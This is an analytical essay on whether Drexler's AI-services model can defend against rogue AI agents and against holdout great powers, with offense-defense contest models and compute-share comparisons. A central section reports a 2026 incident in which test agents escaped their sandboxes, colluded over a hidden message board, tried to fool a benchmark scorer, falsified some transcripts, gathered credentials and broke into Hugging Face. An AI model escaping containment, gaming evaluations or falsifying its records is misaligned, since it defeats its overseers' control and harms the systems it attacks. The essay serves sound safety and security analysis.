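# Rogue actors and great-power holdouts: two different problems for a defense built on AI services

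## AI services, autonomous agents, and two kinds of adversary

Artificial intelligence systems differ in how much they decide for themselves. A translation program takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. Autonomous agents pursue a goal for hours or days and choose their own steps. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns these agents. One that escaped its operators' control, or that a gang or an army aimed at a target, might do harm faster than people could stop it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler makes the fullest case that the world does not need open-ended goal-seekers. He argues that people could get the full benefit of very capable AI from systems that do bounded jobs, and that such systems could also protect the world against dangerous agents.

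In a services-only order, states and firms would use AI as services, build no general autonomous agents, and rely on services for their security. They would protect themselves with a services defense, the use of AI services to find, block and stop dangerous agents. The usual argument for such a defense assumes a small opponent with few computers and no government behind it. That argument may or may not hold against a major military that builds autonomous agents and refuses to give them up.

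### One job, done by a service and by an agent

An AI service, as the term is used here, is an AI system that does a bounded task on request and pursues no lasting goal of its own. For example, the administrator of a hospital with a few thousand networked machines might use an AI system that finds flaws in software. When she uploads the code of the billing program, the system returns a list of flaws, such as an input field that accepts commands it should reject and a password stored in plain text. It then does nothing more until it gets another request. She decides which flaws to fix, when to fix them, and whether to warn the vendor. Drexler defines services as tasks that serve a client, and the client can be another program, such as one that writes a repair for each flaw on the list.

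Now suppose the hospital instructs an AI system to keep its network secure indefinitely, by whatever steps it chooses. The system scans every machine, installs software patches at night, cancels the passwords of people who have left, and disconnects an infusion pump whose software is out of date. When an attack arrives from a server abroad, it may block the server, or break into it and shut it down. Such a system is an autonomous agent, meaning that it pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions without approval for each one.

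The two systems differ mainly in their goals, above all in how long those goals last. They need not differ in intelligence, since the same trained model could be used in both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to seek certain means, including more resources and its own continued operation. The literature calls these convergent instrumental goals. The hospital's agent, for example, can't guard anything if someone switches it off, and extra computers and passwords would help it guard. The flaw-finder has no use for continued operation or extra resources once it has delivered its list. Drexler accepts Bostrom's reasoning for goals of indefinite scope but holds that the same pursuits would only get in the way of a bounded task.

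The boundary between services and agents is less clear than the example suggests. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with the later report, was inclined to use the word "agent" for any system that plans, acts on the world and is best understood as aiming at goals. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense, but it is also a service, because its task ends when it delivers a passenger to an address. His world of services is therefore full of agents with bounded tasks, and a services-only order would rule out general agents with open-ended goals. Many cases fall between the car and the hospital's guard, such as a system told to keep the network secure tonight, or until the audit in March. The later report acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, which would be a problem for anyone writing the rule into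 a treaty.

### General capability from many services

Drexler was responding to an older account of how AI would become very powerful. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, including Bostrom, mostly imagined this happening inside a single system that rewrites itself, grows far more capable than everyone else and then acts on the world. Such a system is usually called an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent.

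Drexler argues that an intelligence explosion could happen without a machine that has goals. If AI keeps improving, it can take over human tasks piece by piece, including the tasks that make up AI research. It can therefore speed that research up and in the end perhaps do all of it. These research tasks, such as devising training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs, and designing chips, are only loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything. Drexler had modest evidence at the time, because by 2017 researchers had used AI systems to find neural-network designs and training procedures better than those people had worked out by hand, although people still had to define the space in which the systems searched.

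The hospital's flaw-finder need not improve itself. A separate development service can collect the flaws it misses across thousands of customers, then train, test and release a better version. If the hospital wants something new, such as a checker for dangerous drug combinations, other services can turn the request into a specification, build candidates, criticize them and deliver the one that passes. Once the services include one that builds new services, together they can do whatever a general intelligence could do, though none of them is a general intelligence. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, and said in the 2018 talk that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI. The development process can produce agents but does not depend on them, so the report describes them as products of AI development, not components of it.

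He concludes from this that the incentive to build a self-transforming agent looks small, because any technology good enough to build one could provide the same results as services, more easily and with less danger. He applies this to war as well as to business. In his view, military competition does not in itself require open-ended, self-directed agents, and leaders will want to keep strategic decisions for themselves in any case. Much depends on this claim, but it is an argument from how tasks divide up and isn't backed by any trial of services against agents. A general staff that doubted it would have an obvious reason to build some agents and test them.

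One support for the argument has also weakened since 2019. Drexler expected separate systems for separate jobs, which made a general agent look harder to build than the services it would replace. Large language models have since combined translation, programming and medical question-answering in one system, and a developer can turn such a model into an agent with a fairly short program. Drexler's later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, still treats the newer practice as confirmation. It argues that AI remains a resource and not an entity, that systems of many components have become dominant, and that what the industry calls "agentic" work organizes behavior around tasks. This description fits a programming agent that receives a fault report, repairs the fault and stops. It fits a system with standing instructions much less well, and no technical barrier prevents developers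 from building such systems.

### A description that is also advice

Drexler explicitly presents the model as both a description of how developers already build and sell AI and a recommendation that they deliberately continue, with guidelines to that effect. He considers this overlap fortunate because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the direction the industry is already taking. But even if the description is true of nearly every firm and laboratory in the world, one government could still reject the recommendation. The model gives that government a reason to doubt that it needs agents, but does not prevent it from building them.

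Drexler expects that someone will build AGI "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to, and he adds that advanced services would make it easier. Without constraints, a fully comprehensive range of services would include building dangerous agents. The hospital could turn its separate services into an autonomous agent without any breakthrough. It would connect the service that finds flaws to the services that write and install repairs, add a standing instruction to keep the network secure, and run the combination in a loop. The combination would meet the definition of an autonomous agent even though each part remained a bounded service. Drexler's remedy is to have strong security services in place before such agents arrive.

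### Rogue actors and holdout states

Those security services would face two kinds of adversary. A rogue actor is an escaped AI agent, or a small group using an AI agent, that no government backs. A copy of the hospital's guard would be a rogue actor if it escaped and kept itself running on stolen accounts, and so would a gang that took the software and used it to attack banks. A holdout state builds or keeps general autonomous agents after others have agreed not to. Its cyber command might run a system closely related to the hospital's, with orders to secure the state's own networks and maintain access to its rivals'. The state may not be breaking any law, since a treaty does not bind a state that never joined it, and its officers may sincerely regard the agents as defensive.

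Real adversaries fall at different points between these two. None of the historical cases below involved an AI agent, but each suggests where such an adversary would fall.

| Adversary | Historical case | Who could act against it |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped agent | The Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread to thousands of computers, well beyond what he intended | Owners of the machines; police |
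| Criminal group | Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 | Police of the country it lives in |
| Group under a government's shelter | Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before the American invasion of 2001 | The host government, or an army willing to enter |
| Middle power | Iraq in the 1990s, under United Nations weapons inspection | A coalition, by sanctions or war |
| Nuclear-armed great power | The Soviet Union, which ran a secret germ-weapons program after signing the 1972 ban | Nobody by force, without risking nuclear war |

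Resources and protection don't increase evenly from row to row. A gang that moves to a friendly country has about as much money and as many computers as before, but foreign police can no longer reach it. This hybrid is as small as a rogue actor and about as well protected as a state. Whether it counts as rogue depends on whether its host helps it or merely tolerates it. Resources jump at the next row, where the adversary has a tax base, laboratories and a legal right to refuse entry to outsiders. In the last row, the adversary can also respond to force with nuclear weapons. North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, fits no single row because it has a small economy and a nuclear deterrent that some larger states lack.

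The 2019 report does not make these distinctions. Drexler reasons that if safety need not greatly slow development, then unsafe development is best viewed as a "bad-actor risk", a category in which he includes both systems that serve abhorrent purposes and the classic danger of an AGI agent that escapes control. This reasoning works well enough for a gang that could have used safe tools and chose not to. It fits a holdout state less well, because the state may believe that giving up agents would make it lose a war, which would give it a reason to refuse even if safety barely slowed development. Calling a developer a bad actor also leaves out its size, whose law applies to it, and what it could do to anyone who tried to stop it, all of which a defender would need to know.

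In the 2018 talk, Drexler wanted more attention on the human decision makers who would use AI capabilities than on high-level AI systems, and he notes in his report that organizations may eagerly pursue the instrumental goals that bounded services lack. The report also covers the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so that they arm too, but it leaves largely open how powerful states would get from there to a stable order. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further by addressing rivalry between states through verification (checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state does what it has promised) and through defensive systems that states could build quickly and in large numbers. Unlike defense against an escaped program, both remedies depend on the rival's conduct, since it must let others check what it is doing or at least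 not attack while they build.

Suppose most states adopt a services-only order and one great power keeps its agents. Can the other states defend themselves against that power with services alone, as they might against a gang? If not, would they need a military exemption that lets their armed forces build or use agents, and could the ban on everyone else survive it? Or would each side's agents give the other a reason to build more, until the services-only order turned into an arms race?

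## How AI services are meant to contain a rogue agent

Drexler accepts that the first very capable agent in the usual story of an AI takeover would be dangerous, but he disputes the story's assumption that the world would have nothing comparable to set against it. Bostrom had written of "superpowers" that an agent might acquire, such as hacking software or manipulating people. An agent has the hacking superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so no more than one agent can have it at a time. Drexler keeps this term and adds "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by present standards but that many systems might share. If security services can already hack as well as the rogue agent when it appears, the agent's hacking is a supercapability but not a superpower.

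To win reliably against a rogue agent of equal skill, defenders need more resources. Drexler argues that in a range of scenarios security systems could have "arbitrarily large advantages in resources" for analysis, planning, gathering intelligence and acting on threats. He also expects AI services to handle split-second responses while people make strategic choices at a human pace, which assumes that the services can respond as quickly as agents act.

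The defenders' own systems might also side with the rogue agent or conspire with each other. Drexler replies that defenders can run many different systems of equal ability, train them on different data, and have them compete with and check one another. He thinks collusion among such systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

### From simulated attacks to real constraints

Drexler's plan has four steps. Suppose the defenders are preparing for an escaped copy of the hospital's guard, which runs on stolen accounts and still has its instruction to keep a network secure.

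The defense begins with a design contest in which AI services play both the attackers, called the red team, and the defenders, called the blue team. The contest needs physical simulations, candidate defenses and a great deal of computing. The red team searches for ways in which a program with stolen accounts might get money, more computers or control of machinery, and the blue team searches for ways to block each attack. Drexler would give the simulated attacker superior abilities, presumably ones that no real system has, but give the defender far larger resources. The contest yields a set of defenses that stop the simulated attacks with an ample margin of safety, and a record of the worst attacks that helps the defenders recognize real threats later.

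The contest fails if the red team overlooks something. Drexler concedes that a thorough search would require a good approximation of what Bostrom calls technological completion, a state in which people have worked out every possible technology, at least as a design. That is a demanding requirement for a first step. Physical simulations also leave out the staff who run the defense, so a system that wins every simulated battle can still lose if a technician sees an alert and decides it can wait.

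Next the defenders build the winning designs and install them before the dangerous agent exists. This takes money, equipment, and the consent of everyone whose networks and buildings have to hold the new systems. The finished defenses have more computing power and hardware than the contests showed to be necessary. Bostrom calls this ordering differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Drexler thinks the resources could be enormous if a civilization treated its security as a critical goal, and he points out that some practical operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees. But a proof covers only the code it is about. It doesn't protect a hospital that puts off the upgrade or whose clerk leaves a password in plain view, and a rogue agent can seek out such hospitals. Early installation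 also means paying for protection before anyone has suffered an attack.

With the defenses in place, the defenders need surveillance to work out an upper limit on what an untrusted actor could physically do. They collect information such as who has large numbers of computers, how much electricity those computers draw, and who can order laboratory equipment. If they know that the escaped guard commands at most a few thousand rented computers and no laboratory, they don't need to know its goals.

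Drexler wants the bound on a rogue agent's capabilities to be reliable without being excessively conservative. If it is too low, the defenders prepare for a weaker opponent than the one they face. If it is too high, they treat ordinary owners of computers, such as hospitals, as threats. The bound is harder to set for software than for a stock of enriched uranium. The agent may be running on other people's machines, and a better program can get more out of the same machines, so a count of equipment may soon be out of date.

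Finally, the defenders choose from the blue team's tested measures and apply enough of them to forestall anything the actor could do within the bound. Against the guard, that might mean closing the stolen accounts, disconnecting the servers it uses, and limiting how many computers an unidentified customer may rent. Drexler expects crude measures to require either strong interventions or tight limits on people's physical resources, while well-designed ones could be milder and easier for people to accept. If the bound is wrong, the measures will be too weak or too strong. They also fail if nobody has authority over the machine in question, or if people find them too intrusive and get rid of them.

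If all four steps work, people are physically safe whatever the rogue agent's goals are, so nobody has to work out how to give it good goals first. Drexler expects that people could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share human values. He contrasts this with a familiar alternative, in which a single well-meaning agent takes control of the world. One of his objections to that alternative is that powerful actors would see it coming and act to prevent it. A worldwide system that could watch and constrain everyone might provoke the same reaction, unless those actors trusted it to be as impartial as he intends.

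### Five conditions

Drexler is open about how much he leaves out. He describes the secure world as something one can envision while bracketing "thorny, path-dependent questions of human perceptions, preferences, objectives, opportunities, and actions". He calls the result an abstract sketch. The bracketed questions take in most of politics. With them set aside, the plan works only if five things are true:

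1. Security services of very high ability arrive before dangerous agents do.
2. Nobody opposes the defenders while they prepare.
3. The defenders have far more resources than the attacker.
4. The defenders may look wherever they need to.
5. The defenders may act on what they find.

Drexler argues for the order of arrival, unopposed preparation and the resource advantage. He leaves permission to look and permission to act implicit in his discussion of surveillance and enforcement, perhaps because they seem unremarkable when the adversary is a runaway program. A government that finds such a program in a domestic data center can usually get a court order.

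Drexler writes that broad services "will (or readily could)" come before agents of comparable ability. "Readily could" makes the order depend on what developers choose. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a related doubt in his review of the report (Slate Star Codex Abridged, *Book Review*, 2019). Developers might train a good general reasoner by letting it practice in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo learned Go by playing against itself. Alexander suspected that this process, which resembles evolution, could produce agent-like drives as a by-product. If agents turned out to be easier to "evolve" than services, they might come first, and their designers might not realize they had built agents.

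The argument for unopposed preparation is that civilizations as a whole can be expected to gather resources and use them for goals as important as security. This is fairly convincing for a future gang or an escaped program, because an adversary that doesn't exist yet can't interfere. But the argument is about civilization as a whole, and preparation would also need the agreement of companies that dislike inspection and governments that distrust whoever is preparing.

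### Can a rogue agent survive on its own?

Much of the early worry about rogue agents was about their ability to copy themselves. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI agents can do, published an analysis of how self-copying agents might spread outside anyone's control. METR considered whether such agents could earn money, such as through email fraud, buy computing power with it, and distribute themselves over hidden sites that the authorities would struggle to find and close. It found no decisive barrier, based on estimates of criminal revenue and computing costs rather than observations of agents doing these things.

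If they were right, the defenders' main difficulty with a rogue actor would be finding it. All the agents together might control only a tiny fraction of the world's computers and still survive, because nobody would know which computers to switch off. The bound from Drexler's third step would have to cover every machine that might host a copy.

Tests have since replaced some of the estimates. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers at Palisade Research showed that AI agents could break into vulnerable machines, copy the trained model's parameters onto them, and start copies that could continue the attack. The test did not show how long such copies would last if the machines' owners were looking for them. Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* reports on a later METR study of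 rogue deployments, which are agents running without their developer's permission. METR's researchers expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The closest thing to a full trial came by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software, and had disabled some safeguards to see their full ability. It had set the agents to work separately in sealed environments, but some of them got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some of it.

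The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of these agents then joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so most took no part that the investigators could see. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of them. They also acknowledge that their data missed a small part of the activity.

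The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to the agents' joint effort to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's scorer never made the check the agents were trying to get around. The effort did not raise their scores. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical postmortem, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

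The intrusion was still serious. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13, and on July 16 the company announced that it had detected the intrusion and responded. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to assess whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The agents had regained internet access on July 8, but OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered them only on July 19, after a security alert. Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20.

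There had been earlier signs. Agents in training runs had been leaving each other messages since May, and late that month an internal team saw both the messages and unauthorized internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which investigators traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In response to a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised software service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed the evaluations two days later. The leaders who handled that response did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

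Several things ended the attack. Hugging Face's staff closed the flaws, removed the intruder from the affected machines, rebuilt them and replaced stolen credentials. They also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Many of the agents had already stopped running early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. OpenAI's staff halted the ExploitGym evaluations after the alert of July 19. They disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By July 23 OpenAI had reported that every run of that family of research models was shut down, but on July 29 its staff found one more version still in use.

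All of this took only an owner's ordinary power over its equipment. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off once it understood what they were doing. An agent that had copied itself onto strangers' machines, as in Palisade's test, could not be switched off this way.

### Which conditions held

The two companies stood in different positions, and the conditions held to different degrees for each.

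| Condition | OpenAI, which ran the agents | Hugging Face, which they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Services before agents | Defensive services existed, but OpenAI had not applied them to these tests | Yes, in part: AI-assisted detection was already running |
| Unopposed preparation | Yes | Yes |
| Far more resources | Yes: it owned the computers the agents ran on | Uncertain: the agents were drawing on OpenAI's computing |
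| May look | Yes, down to the agents' written reasoning | Only on its own systems |
| May act | Yes | Only on its own systems |

OpenAI had nearly everything the plan requires, and its agents were still at large for eleven days. The failure came in the plan's steps, mainly deployment. The company says the guardrails in its commercial products would have recognized the agents' behavior as unsafe, but the evaluations ran without them. When alerts did come, the people who read them did not understand them. The five conditions are better seen as the minimum the plan needs, since a defender can meet them and still lose through carelessness.

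Permission to act doesn't guarantee quick action either. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026. The complaint alleges that another agent escaped its test environment on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. The complaint also alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing, which were not necessarily successful attacks. No court has tested these claims.

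Hugging Face's side of the story better supports the case for a services defense. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security signals with finding the intrusion. Staff then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and, by their own estimate, did in hours what would usually take days. This is the kind of work that Drexler had in mind.

Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. The attacking agents, by contrast, were running with reduced safeguards. A defense built on AI services must ensure that defenders can use those services, and Drexler's four steps do not cover cases in which rules meant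 to keep AI safe block the defenders.

Drexler expects that collusion among many systems will be easy to disrupt, but in this incident hundreds of agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found each other and divided up the work. Drexler can fairly point out that they were copies of a few closely related models, and that he recommends diverse systems with competing tasks. But OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training that taught agents to cooperate, and other developers will want cooperative agents too.

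Drexler's other argument was that bounded tasks give a system little reason to seek power. Each of these agents had only to solve one problem on a test, but some began collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. The most likely explanation is that the tasks had a limited goal but almost no limit on effort. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the research model had been trained in a way that rewarded persistence. His argument relies on limits on time and resources as well as a limited goal, so a developer who wanted that protection would have to set those limits and make it acceptable for a system to give up.

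OpenAI could monitor the agents by reading their transcripts, but the agents had been researching how to falsify the transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them too. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, all of it on a small scale. If defenders base their bound on records that the agent can edit, falsified records can make the bound wrong.

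### When a person is behind the agent

OpenAI wanted its agents stopped as soon as it understood what they were doing, but many attackers would want theirs to keep running. The experts who spoke to Live Science about self-copying agents were less worried about AI going out of control on its own than about criminals using agents to automate hacking methods that already work.

Alexander had pointed out the same gap in 2019. He liked the plan, which he described as superintelligent anomaly detectors noticing rogue agents, strategic planners working out how to get rid of them, and military research services designing weapons to fight them. But in his reading, on Slate Star Codex Abridged, Drexler was more concerned about misuse by people, yet gave it little space. Drexler seemed to hope that the usual processes would deal with it, or that well-meaning people would have superintelligent services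 of their own. Alexander joked that people might one day repeat the slogan about good guys and bad guys with guns, but with AI in place of the guns.

He also passed on a concern from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI may be better at measurable goals, such as raising a company's profits, than at vague ones, such as treating its customers well. For the same reason, AI may be better at attack than at defense. It is much easier to tell whether a break-in has succeeded than whether a security measure is mild enough for people to accept, which the services must judge in Drexler's fourth step.

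Alexander also doubted that people would be content with services. If services were less effective than agents because they only handed their plans to a person for approval, he expected that there would eventually be pressure to build agents. He noted that Drexler disagreed, and admitted that he did not understand why.

Among the human misusers Alexander listed criminals and enemy militaries together, although the police can arrest only the criminals.

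## How much the defender's advantage in resources matters

Drexler's plan allows for an attacker more skilled than the defender and relies on the defender's greater resources to compensate. Whether those resources are enough depends on how many more resources it takes to defend than to attack, and on the resource margin, the ratio of the defender's usable resources to the attacker's.

### A formula for contests

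Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and war often use a contest success function, a formula that turns what each side spends into a chance of winning. A common version gives the defender's chance of holding off an attack as

(kD)^r / ((kD)^r + A^r)

D and A are the defender's and the attacker's resources, measured in any common unit, such as dollars or computers. The defender's effectiveness, k, is how much one unit of defense achieves compared with one unit of attack. The exponent r determines how much the outcome depends on resources rather than luck. When r is high, the side with more resources, adjusted for effectiveness, nearly always wins.

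With r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which the defender holds kD tickets and the attacker holds A. Suppose attack is ten times cheaper than defense, so k = 0.1. This is a pessimistic assumption, but some evidence points that way. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum essay on the falling price of weapons, reports that drones knocked out a third of Ukraine's electrical grid in a week even though only 20 percent of them survived. The essay predicts that better AI navigation will make such drones harder to jam.

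The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured k or r for attacks by AI agents. The formula also leaves out almost everything about how a real attack unfolds, but it is useful for showing how the same defense fares against two very different opponents.

Suppose the defender has 10,000 units of resources, which give it 1,000 tickets. A rogue actor with one unit has one ticket, so it loses 99.9 percent of single attempts. The defender needs ten times as many units per ticket as the attacker, but that disadvantage hardly matters here.

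But a rogue actor can try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent after 100 attempts and about 50 percent after 700. The attacker may not get that many attempts, because each failure warns the defender. A software attacker can use its full strength every time, since its computers survive a failed break-in. A rogue actor that uses up its resources gains nothing from repetition. If it spreads its one unit of resources over 100 attempts, its chance of any success is still about 0.1 percent.

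Suppose instead that the attacker is a state with half the defender's resources. It has 5,000 tickets to the defender's 1,000, so the defense holds only 17 percent of the time. To hold 99 percent of the time, the defender would need 99 tickets for each of the state's, or 495,000 tickets from the same 10,000 units. This would require raising k from 0.1 to 49.5, so that a defender's ticket takes about one-fiftieth as many resources as an attacker's instead of ten times as many. Even then, a state that made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a state is far more likely than a gang to be able to try again after a first failure.

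The defender could instead keep k the same and use more resources than the attacker. At k = 0.1, the defender needs ten times the attacker's resources for an even chance and 990 times for a 99 percent chance. A defender can easily reach that ratio against a gang, but no country or alliance has 990 times the resources of a great power.

These results depend heavily on r, as the same two adversaries show when r changes and k stays at 0.1:

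| r | Rogue actor: at least one success in 100 attempts | State: defense holds a single attempt | k needed to hold 99% against the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 31% | about 4,900 |
| 1 | 10% | 17% | about 50 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 4% | about 5 |

If luck plays a large part (r = 0.5), even the rogue actor will probably get through eventually. If resources matter a great deal (r = 2), the rogue actor has almost no chance and the state is more dangerous than before, though a smaller improvement in k would be enough to stop the state. In every row, a single attempt by the state is much more likely to succeed than one by the rogue actor.

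### What the defender gets for its money

A single value of k is also a simplification. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that defining a single offense-defense balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, because people use the phrase for several things, including the incentive to attack, the damage an attack does and the influence an aggressor gains by threatening one. A defender might have a good k for protecting a bank's accounts and a terrible one for stopping a pathogen.

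Biology is the most worrying case. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI system that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable system may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one, so a defender with better technology can still lose. The same paper points out that when a field nears its performance ceiling, the leader's advantage in quality shrinks, and much then depends on whether the technology inherently favors attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that work on defensive AI can speed up attacks, since attackers can also use a tool that finds software flaws.

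The attacker can also change k by spending. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an arms race in AI for computer security and tracks the ratio of the attacker's marginal effectiveness to the defender's. When the ratio is below 1, another unit of defensive AI reduces insecurity by more than another unit of offensive AI increases it. At the start of the race, the ratio depends only on how well each side's AI works. Once both sides have invested, it also includes what the paper calls an erosion premium, because the attacker's AI makes the defender's existing AI less effective. This premium grows with the defender's existing investment. A gang probably can't do much of this, because learning to blind another side's detection systems takes research. A state with its own laboratories can, so the defender may face a lower k against a state than against a gang, as well as a smaller margin.

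### When both sides invest more

Another weakness of the formula is that its answer depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, so doubling both sides' spending doesn't change it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that this is wrong in many real contests. They criticize earlier scholars for describing the balance as a fixed ratio, such as $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defense. That would imply that $6 million is exactly enough to overcome $2 million, and there is no reason to expect that.

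Their clearest example is the search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Say the hospital's billing program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D and fixes them. The expected number that the attacker can still use is

A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws, if each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds eight, the number drops to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has no usable flaws. More effort on both sides first favors the attacker and then the defender, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling.

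In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the same thing happens with ground invasions. When armies are small, the attacker can concentrate on a gap in the defender's line. Once they are large enough, the defender can fill the line, and because only so many troops can usefully fight at one point, the attacker can no longer gather a big enough local advantage. They think France would plausibly have done noticeably better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost seems to have been one reason France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier.

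In the software model, a defender that has found every flaw is safe whether the attacker has half its resources or ten times as many. This is encouraging for a defense built on AI services, because services that search for flaws could move defenders toward that point. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may be more likely than people to find the same flaws as each other, which also favors the defender.

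Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice software changes constantly, and they say defense wins decisively only if defenders can find large majorities of the flaws faster than new ones appear. They call the short-term effect of automated search ambiguous. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so extra effort by defenders does little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low levels of investment.

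Defenders also have to spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the scaling argument to organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, stresses that if the attacker invests and the defender doesn't, the attacker gains regardless of what the theory predicts about scale. Apple's and Google's security spending partly protects their customers, but many of those customers, like the hospital with the billing program, also run their own software that nobody else will check. A determined state can look for organizations that have fallen behind, and it may need to breach only one.

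Some contests never reach the favorable stage. In a standard model of missile defense that Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow, a defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles, and each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its target. If every missile that gets past them strikes, the expected number of strikes is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is one half, ten missiles against ten interceptors result in five strikes, and 100 against 100 result in 50. Doubling both sides doubles the damage unless the defender can fill the air so densely with interceptors that nothing gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. They consider drone swarms more promising for the defender, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they are far from certain of this.

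An attacker may also respond to a stronger defense by giving up. In the model of *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker at first matches a defender's rising investment. Once that investment passes a threshold, competing is no longer worthwhile and the attacker cuts back. At a higher level, which the paper calls the price of deterrence, the attacker stops altogether. This plausibly describes a gang that breaks into computers for profit. The paper tentatively compares it to the Soviet Union's exhaustion in the Cold War, but the Soviet Union kept up the race for four decades. A holdout state that believes its survival is at stake may likewise carry on long after a business would have quit.

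### Who has the world's AI computing

Computing is the easiest resource to compare when judging how large a margin defenders could have against a great power, although the counts disagree. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to report, in *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72 percent of the AI computing added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

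Chinese sources give a narrower gap. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering as saying that China has 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States has 46 percent. His figures appear to cover computing in general, which would partly explain why the gap is narrower.

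The following table applies the formula to these shares, with r = 1 and k = 0.1 as before. The last row reverses the roles.

| Defender against holdout | Shares of computing | Resource margin | Defense holds | k needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States against China, AI computing added since 2022 | 72% and 10% | 7.2 | 42% | 14 |
| United States against China, AI supercomputers in March 2025 | 75% and 15% | 5 | 33% | 20 |
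| United States against China, Wu's figures | 46% and 21% | 2.2 | 18% | 45 |
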